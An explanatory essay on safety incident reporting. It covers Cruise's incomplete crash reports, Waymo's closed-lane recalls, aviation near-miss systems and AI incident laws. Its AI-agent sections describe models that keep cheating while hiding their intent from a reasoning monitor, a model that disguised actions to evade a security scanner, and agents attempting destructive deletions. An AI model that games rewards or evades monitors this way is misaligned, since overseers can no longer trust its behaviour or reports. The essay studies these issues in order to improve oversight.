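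That afternoon Cruise filed its one-day written report, on a form meant to cover "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The paralegal who drafted it told the law firm that he had not known about the dragging. Nobody involved in approving the draft discussed adding it. The paralegal filed the ten-day report, which listed no updates, without a lawyer's review.

The DMV and Cruise still disagree about how much of the video Cruise played at their meeting. The department maintains that the video ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who attended recalled playing all of it, but one agreed with the department. A forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought that Cruise had probably played the full video but that connection trouble may well have hidden the dragging. Two employees also told the firm they had heard that a colleague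 was relieved the department had not noticed it.

Accounts of the phone call conflict in a similar way. The Cruise employee who made it recalled offering the video. In a declaration published by the California Public Utilities Commission (2023), the commission's analyst denied this and said the employee had described the car as stopping immediately.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" mentality. The firm had not interviewed the regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included Cruise's owner, General Motors, and that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

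Ten months later, Cruise also accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The charge concerned the written report, not the failed video.

Cruise's fines and penalties came to about $2.1 million. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, and NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million penalty. The state commission's penalty was $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and losing them cost the company far more than the penalties. Cruise never got the permits back, and General Motors later stopped funding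 its robotaxi service.

The omission left the number of recorded crashes unchanged but removed the only part of this crash that was clearly the fault of Cruise's software, since another driver had caused the first impact. The fault extended beyond this car, and Luu notes that Cruise recalled 950 systems. Anyone who relied on the first two written reports would have put the crash down to bad luck and missed the defect in the fleet.

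Cruise also filed no narrative collision report with the DMV. It read the rule as covering only cars on a testing permit, and this car had a deployment permit. The California State Assembly's account of the old rules supports that reading. The most serious crash in the company's history was therefore exempt, and Cruise didn't need to deceive anyone to avoid filing the report.

### Intent and incentives

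The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) explains that a company can break the commission's rules by leaving out essential facts, even if nobody intended to deceive. This is a sensible standard for safety records, because an incomplete report misleads an analyst who relies on it, whatever the reason for the omission.

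Motive matters more when choosing a remedy. Penalties can deter lies, and a dated note can explain an honest change of definition. Neither helps much when people change what they do on the road because of the measure, since every entry in the record can then be accurate.

Suppose a company praises its test teams for long runs without a disengagement. A safety driver who sees a cyclist wobble then has a reason to wait and see whether the car responds safely. At 30 mph, the car travels 44 feet closer for every second the driver waits. In the invented example below, two drivers each cover 100,000 miles and meet 500 doubtful situations, 50 of which would end in a collision if the driver did nothing.

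| | Cautious driver | Driver who waits |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 500 | 50 |
| Miles per disengagement | 200 | 2,000 |
| Takeovers that come too late | 1 | 5 |

The published figure improves tenfold while collisions rise fivefold. This danger is plausible but undocumented. The effect could not have shown up in California's reports, because they did not record when a driver decided against taking over.

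Companies criticised the metric themselves. In January 2020, Cruise co-founder Kyle Vogt argued in an essay, "The Disengagement Myth", that the figures did not show whether a car was ready for commercial service. The next month, Waymo said that disengagement figures gave no relevant insight into its system's abilities or how it compared with others, although it had publicised the halving of its own disengagement rate a year earlier.

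Waymo and Cruise, the two critics, were themselves being measured by disengagement rates, but both were doing well. In the filings for 2019, Waymo reported 13,219 miles per disengagement and Cruise 12,221, behind Baidu's 18,050. Losing first place may have given them a motive to criticize the measure, though companies further down the table had a stronger one. Zhao and colleagues, who had no fleet of their own, also rejected the disengagement rate as a safety indicator that year.

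Companies were right that disengagement rates are a poor measure of safety, but they should still be judged on some evidence. The data they disclose instead is a better test of their good faith. In October 2020, Waymo published data on its vehicles' contacts, both real and simulated. Three years later, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the company left the dragging out of its initial reports to federal regulators.

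### The same methods with AI agents

A company that runs AI agents often has more control over its count than a car company does, because it may write the rubric, operate the monitor and decide which sessions to scan. It could lower the count by rewriting the rubric to exclude mistakes that the agent later repaired, or by raising the threshold for a "severe" episode. Both changes may be reasonable, since a rubric that flags too much harmless work wastes reviewers' time. But the count would fall immediately even if the agents behaved as before.

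A company can lower its rate of flagged episodes by including unmonitored sessions in the denominator. Suppose it finds 100 flagged episodes in a million monitored sessions, a rate of one in 10,000. If it then launches an unmonitored product that adds another million sessions, and divides the same 100 flags by all two million, the rate halves. The denominator should include only monitored sessions.

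Training a model on its monitor's verdicts is harder to judge, because it may reduce bad behaviour and also teach the model to avoid detection. Suppose agents cause 100 dangerous episodes a month and the monitor catches 80. After training, they cause 60 and the monitor catches 10. Dangerous episodes have fallen by 40% and flags by 88%, while the share of episodes the monitor catches has dropped from 80% to 17%.

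In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found experimental evidence for this effect. They penalised a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. Under strong pressure the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions in its reasoning. The other three methods are possibilities that follow from how monitoring works, and the examples above do not describe any particular company.

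### Which remedies would have helped at Cruise?

**Frozen definitions** would stop a company from improving its trend by changing what counts as an event. A company with a good reason to change a definition could report under both versions for a year. Frozen definitions would have achieved little at Cruise, because the federal form already asked for post-crash details, but some employees believed it covered only the collision. A specific question, such as whether the car moved after the first contact, would have been harder to answer incompletely.

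**Giving auditors access to raw logs** would have helped most. According to Luu's timeline, the full video was available at 2:14 am, more than nine hours before the DMV meeting. If the DMV could have downloaded it, the presenter's internet connection would not have mattered. By Cruise employees' account, NHTSA learned of the dragging from the file Cruise sent. However, access would not have corrected the written reports, and it helps only if officials review the records, which they can do for a 45-second video but not for tens of millions of agent sessions.

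**Random samples of unflagged sessions** address that problem of scale by checking what a monitor has missed. They would not have exposed the omission at Cruise, because staff knew about the crash within minutes. Randomly comparing filed reports with the underlying video might have revealed a wider weakness in Cruise's reporting. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise later had to add necessary details to four other crash reports, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

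**Planted test events**, such as harmless imitations of destructive commands, show whether a monitor or a reviewer catches a known danger. For Cruise, a staged crash with a dummy on a test track might have exposed the software fault before anyone was hurt. A reporting drill might have shown that the ten-day report depended on one paralegal, or that staff found the company's incident playbook too much work to follow. The drill would have been a poor test of candour, because employees have little reason to hide an invented crash.

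**Paired measures** combine two figures that are hard to manipulate together. Publishing collisions alongside disengagements would expose a driver who waits too long to take over. A company that runs AI agents could publish its flag rate alongside the share of planted events its monitor caught, or keep a second monitor whose verdicts never influence training. At Cruise, pairing a crash count with an injury count would have missed the dragging, since the crash would have appeared once in each. Comparing the company's account with an independent one would have worked better. The DMV reported that it learned of the dragging from another government agency.

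NHTSA's settlement with Cruise used several of these ideas. For two years, the company had to report every 90 days its mileage by zip code and whether each car had a safety driver. It also had to list important software updates, known traffic violations and the safety thresholds it used to decide whether to expand or cut back. Mileage by zip code would make it harder to hide a shift to easier streets, and a list of updates would let an analyst separate one version's record from the next. None of these figures would have revealed that a car had dragged someone, so NHTSA also required Cruise to produce a plan for objectively describing the software's role in each crash.

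## Which near misses must be reported, and who acts on them

Cruise left the worst part of a crash out of reports it was legally required to file. Many near misses don't legally have to be reported at all. A robotaxi can speed through a closed construction lane and hit nothing, or an AI agent can try to wipe a database and fail, without anyone having to tell a regulator.

### Would an event without harm be reportable?

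The main US reporting rule for self-driving cars is a standing general order that NHTSA, the federal highway safety regulator, issued in 2021 and narrowed in 2025. Companies must report a crash if the automation was on at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. They have five days to report more serious crashes, such as those that injure a pedestrian, set off an airbag or require the automated car to be towed. They must report lesser crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000.

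NHTSA's Standing General Order can require a report of a crash even if nobody is hurt, but it doesn't require one if there was no crash. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a five-day report from May 2026 about a freeway crash between a Waymo and another car. No injuries were reported, but the Waymo needed a tow.

US recall law covers some of what the order leaves out. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must tell NHTSA, even if the defect hasn't hurt anyone. But this duty usually begins only when the company itself concludes that there is a defect.

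The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to report "serious incidents" to national authorities, normally within 15 days. These are incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A breach of rights can occur without physical damage, but the other three categories all require harm. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for this duty, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems.

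Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. The EU's voluntary code of practice explains how they can meet it, and covers slightly more than the Act's definition of a serious incident. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. These include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), even if nobody has yet misused them.

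California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. Three of the law's four kinds of incident involve actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This looks similar to the behaviour of the model that OpenAI paused before July 2026, which had disguised its actions to get past a security scanner. Whether that was reportable would depend on how much OpenAI thought the behaviour raised the risk of catastrophe.

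| Rule | Who reports | Is an event without harm reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's standing order | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | No, there must be a crash, though not an injury |
| US recall law | Vehicle manufacturers | Yes, if it leads the manufacturer to conclude that a safety defect exists |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models | Generally no |
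| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Yes, for a serious cybersecurity breach such as stolen weights |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Only for deception that shows a greater risk of catastrophe |

None of these rules would normally require a report when a safeguard stops a coding agent from deleting a company's database. Companies' own monitors now record this kind of near miss more easily than any other.

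### Four ways a rule can miss an incident

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI Act and SB 53 as they stood in April 2026. It also proposes eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and applies them to ten cases, classifying each as "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer support) or "discard". It identifies four design patterns that cause rules to miss incidents.

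Some reporting rules require confirmed harm even when the danger comes earlier. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. The developer can see the theft, but what the thief does next happens outside its systems, so it may never learn that the theft led to harm. The people who see the harm may not know about the theft.

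The second pattern is judging incidents one at a time. At the peak of one episode, users of Grok, xAI's AI model, made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Gomez and colleagues rated a single image at severity 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, but the whole episode at 4 or 5. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause. The same approach would suit AI agents, since a thousand blocked deletions with the same cause would point to a serious fault even though one alone may mean little.

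Some thresholds are also impractical. A developer can't easily program a monitor to detect an "infringement of obligations" under EU law. SB 53's threshold for catastrophe is much clearer, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, but so high that it excludes many serious events. The financial rules use several lower thresholds, such as an outage that affects more than 100,000 clients or lasts over 24 hours.

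Finally, the rules apply to separate events, but some harms are continuous, with no start date that would trigger a report. For example, OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

Gomez and colleagues propose a different trigger for each kind of problem. Three events would call for immediate escalation without proof of harm: a model helping someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer losing control of its model. They took the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, under which countries must report even a single case of smallpox. A narrowly averted incident would also trigger an alert if it revealed a weakness that other systems or countries may share. For continuous harms, regulators would set a baseline and act when the rate,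 severity or distribution changed abnormally.

The near-miss criterion worked as intended in the case of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and found 1.5 million access tokens that attackers could have used. Although the actual damage was low, the case triggered an alert under the framework.

Another case shows a gap in the framework. OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The framework excluded the case because the AI had not caused the attack, although anyone running a warning system should investigate an unheeded flag.

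The test provides little evidence about false alarms, because all ten cases were notable enough for the researchers to choose them. A fair test of the near-miss criterion would include hundreds of trivial failures and count how many set off an alert. The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the cases differently and regulators have too few recorded incidents to establish normal levels.

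### How aviation gets people to report

No binding AI rule that Gomez and colleagues reviewed requires near-miss reporting. In American aviation, people report near misses mostly because it is safe for them to do so.

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can send a report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and cannot punish pilots. NASA's analysts read the report, remove identifying details, and send the pilot a receipt. They warn the FAA and others about urgent hazards and add some of the anonymous reports to a public database.

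The FAA can't use these reports to punish people, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. If it learns of the mistake in some other way, it can still find a violation. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was unintentional, the pilot has a receipt for a report made within ten days, and the pilot had no violation in the previous five years.

The system had received more than two million reports by 2023, according to Wei and Heim, and has revealed hazards that no other source had recorded. The FAA also runs or sponsors at least eight voluntary programmes for groups including flight attendants, technicians and air traffic controllers.

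The protection that encourages people to report also distorts the numbers. A pilot who thinks a controller noticed a mistake has a strong reason to file, while a pilot who was in equal danger but broke no rule has much less to gain. Nobody files a report about an uneventful flight, so the system does not measure exposure. Several people may also report the same event, and even after analysts merge the duplicates, the number of reports of a problem is only a minimum for how often it occurred.

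A successful publicity campaign to encourage reporting could make flying look more dangerous even as it becomes safer. If 100 events occur in a year and people report 30% of them, NASA gets 30 reports. If the number of events then falls by 20% to 80 but the reporting rate doubles to 60%, NASA gets 48 reports, 60% more than before.

Copying the system has proved difficult. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing. The companies compete fiercely, share little about their models, and have almost no unions, which help to run some of the FAA's other programmes. Close cooperation could also make a regulator too friendly to the companies it oversees.

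### Learning or punishment

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and found few systems that both helped people learn and held them to account. These goals conflict because people need to feel safe enough to admit mistakes, but holding someone to account requires identifying who was responsible. People will report fewer mistakes to an agency that also issues fines.

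Punishment can still make people safer. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, perhaps because companies took more care. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

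The usual solution is to run separate systems. Companies must report deaths and serious injuries to a regulator, while individuals can voluntarily report near misses to a body that can't punish them. The experts Wei and Heim cite agree that people who report their own near misses should not be punished, since no harm resulted. Mandatory reports from manufacturers make up an estimated 90% of the reports in the US drug regulator's central database, but a rule limited to serious harm will collect few near misses, even if every company complies.

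### When the witness is a log

Aviation protects pilots who report near misses because fear might otherwise keep them silent. An AI agent's log records a blocked command even if someone would prefer to hide it, so anonymity doesn't make the log more complete. But the company that owns the log decides what it contains, how long to keep it, who may search it and what to tell a regulator. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers hold almost all the early evidence for most types of AI incident and have the least incentive to report it.

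A company may also be better off not searching its logs for near misses. If it finds 50 blocked attempts to delete customers' data, a court could later ask why it did nothing after the first ten, whereas a company that never searched can say it didn't know. A promise not to punish near misses would reduce this problem only if companies also had a duty to search. Regulators could, for example, agree not to fine a company for the near misses it finds, but fine it for deleting logs or skipping a scheduled search.

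One major advantage of machine logs over pilots' reports is that they can also record exposure, such as the number of sessions. If a company runs the same search on the same kind of log each month, it can divide the number of near misses it finds by the number of sessions and follow a real trend. For this to work, the monitor has to catch the same share of near misses each month, and somebody outside the company has to check that it did.

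Reports from people still matter, because an engineer may understand a danger that the company's search was not designed to find. SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation when they report catastrophic risks. This is closer to traditional whistleblower protection than to aviation's system, where people report ordinary mistakes without having to accuse an employer.

### Waymo and the closed lanes

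In 2026 a series of near misses led to action before anyone got hurt. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, describes the first 13. In April, six robotaxis drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

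| Dates in 2026 | Entries | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided on a recall on 8 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | No response before the next three entries appears in the sources on the recall |
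| 9 November | 3 | California barred driverless Waymo cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November |

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The filing includes only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human driver, although ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) described the recall as covering nearly the entire US fleet. The November recall covered 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently the whole driverless fleet, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

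For the June recall, Waymo changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when a car might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. The autumn entries show that these changes did not solve the problem, but not whether they helped. There were 13 entries in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn, and nobody outside Waymo knows how many closures its cars passed safely in either period. The entries also came in clusters, with 12 of the first 13 on two days, so they are weaker evidence of a trend than separate failures would be.

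On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's DMV, whose 2026 rules gave it broader enforcement tools, decided that Waymo's driverless freeway operations were an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The department cited repeated entries into areas where construction crews were present. It made the decision despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

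Waymo paused freeway rides in its other cities as well. The company said there were no reports of collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A second recall filed the same day followed a collision. Before that collision, a Waymo had obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

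The best argument against the ban is Waymo's overall record. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* cites company figures that put its rates of serious crashes and injury crashes far below those of human drivers. If its cars are also that much safer on freeways, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents, because some passengers will travel with human drivers instead.

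But those figures are averages over all of Waymo's driverless miles, and the company began taking passengers on freeways only in 2025. The average could be low even if the cars had a serious weakness in an uncommon situation, such as passing roadside workers at freeway speed.

The eleven entries without a collision are also only weak evidence of safety, since they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision in as many as 24% of entries. The true figure is probably much lower, but at the autumn pace there would be about 100 entries a year, so even a 1% chance of collision per entry would mean roughly one collision a year. The DMV therefore had a good case for restricting freeway driving while leaving Waymo's cars on other streets, where most of the evidence for their safety comes from.

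Waymo's cars have also illegally passed stopped school buses. Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, wrote to the company about 19 documented cases in Austin and asked whether it planned a recall. Waymo updated its software in late 2025. Claims Journal reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, because most of the violations occurred after it. In both the school bus and closed-lane cases, people acted fairly quickly on harmless events but couldn't tell whether the remedy was good enough.

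### Why a good ending reassures people

A safe outcome can make people underestimate the danger they were in. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision-making in organisations, tested this in experiments published in 2008 by asking people to judge the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or succeeded only through luck. People rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed.

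In another experiment, people had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover when a dust storm might wreck its wheels. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to take the risk. Dillon and Tinsley found that they felt safer even though they did not think a storm had become less likely.

If nobody knows how often a near miss ends badly, it is reasonable to treat each one that ends well as weak evidence that the chance is low. In the rover experiment, though, everyone had the same information about how likely a storm was to cause damage, so a few lucky drives should have made little difference.

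NASA's managers had faced the same problem in real life. Foam had broken off the space shuttle's fuel tank on many flights without causing a disaster, and managers came to treat it as a maintenance issue. In 2003, damage from a piece of foam destroyed the shuttle *Columbia* and killed all seven astronauts.

In later experiments with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people took fewer precautions when the description of a near miss suggested they were safe, but more when it made clear how easily the event could have ended in disaster. "No collisions or injuries" is a description of the first kind. A report on the same events could also state each car's speed and its distance from the nearest worker. Reporting forms with fields for these details might make it harder for managers to dismiss a near miss because it ended well.

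### Deciding in advance when to act

A company or regulator can also reduce the influence of a lucky outcome by deciding beforehand how it will respond to near misses. Its rule needs to define the event, the period or amount of exposure over which events are counted, the threshold for acting, the action, and the condition for ending that action. For example, Waymo could have decided in advance that three entries into closed freeway lanes within 30 days would stop driverless freeway trips until an outside assessor had approved the fix.

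Waymo's cars would have passed that threshold on 19 April. But the company's safety committee began meeting the next day and restricted freeway driving without it, so the threshold would hardly have sped up the response. The condition for returning would have mattered more, because Waymo decided for itself when its fixes were good enough, and both times the entries resumed. California now requires the company to demonstrate that its corrective actions work, but Potter reports no timeline for the decision.

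A numerical condition would make the requirement clearer. If the cars drove past 300 closures without entering one, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that they enter fewer than one in 100. Waymo could collect this evidence safely, since it still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The closures would have to vary, because driving past the same set of cones 300 times would show little about how the cars handle other closures.

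The threshold itself involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed warnings. If events are independent and average λ a month, the chance of at least *k* in a given month is

$$P(N \ge k) = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^i}{i!}$$

The table uses a hypothetical fleet that normally averages one entry a month. It compares the chance of at least one false alarm in a normal year with the chance of an alarm in the first month after the average rises to four.

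| Entries in a month that set off the trigger | False alarm in a normal year | Alarm in the first month after the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 76% |
| 4 | 21% | 57% |
| 5 | 4% | 37% |

A threshold of three catches most real increases quickly, but it would stop a normal fleet in most years. Each false alarm would cost the company money and send some passengers back to human drivers. A threshold of five avoids nearly all false alarms but usually fails to detect a real increase in its first month. One compromise is to start an outside review at three events and suspend service at five. A single badly marked closure could trap five cars in an hour, so the rule should state in advance whether that counts as one event or five.

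Some events should be escalated after a single case. Gomez and colleagues would immediately escalate the theft of a powerful model's weights, because it may leave no time to wait for a second case. A threshold of one makes sense when the event is rare, easy to recognise and potentially disastrous, but it would be unworkable for blocked commands that occur thousands of times a day.

A trigger also gives people a reason not to report. Suppose the threshold is four and the average has risen to four events a month. If staff report every event, the count has a 57% chance of reaching the threshold in the first month. If fear of a shutdown leads them to report only half, the chance falls to 14%. A company could also lower the count by arguing that a lane was only partly closed.

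Triggers therefore work best with events that outsiders can check. A state transport department knows which freeway lanes it has closed, and could compare those closures with the cars' location data without relying on Waymo staff to report incidents. AI agents seldom leave such evidence outside the company, so an auditor would need access to the company's logs. Confidential reports from staff should not count towards a trigger, because an engineer who could shut down a service by describing a near miss would have good reason not to report it.
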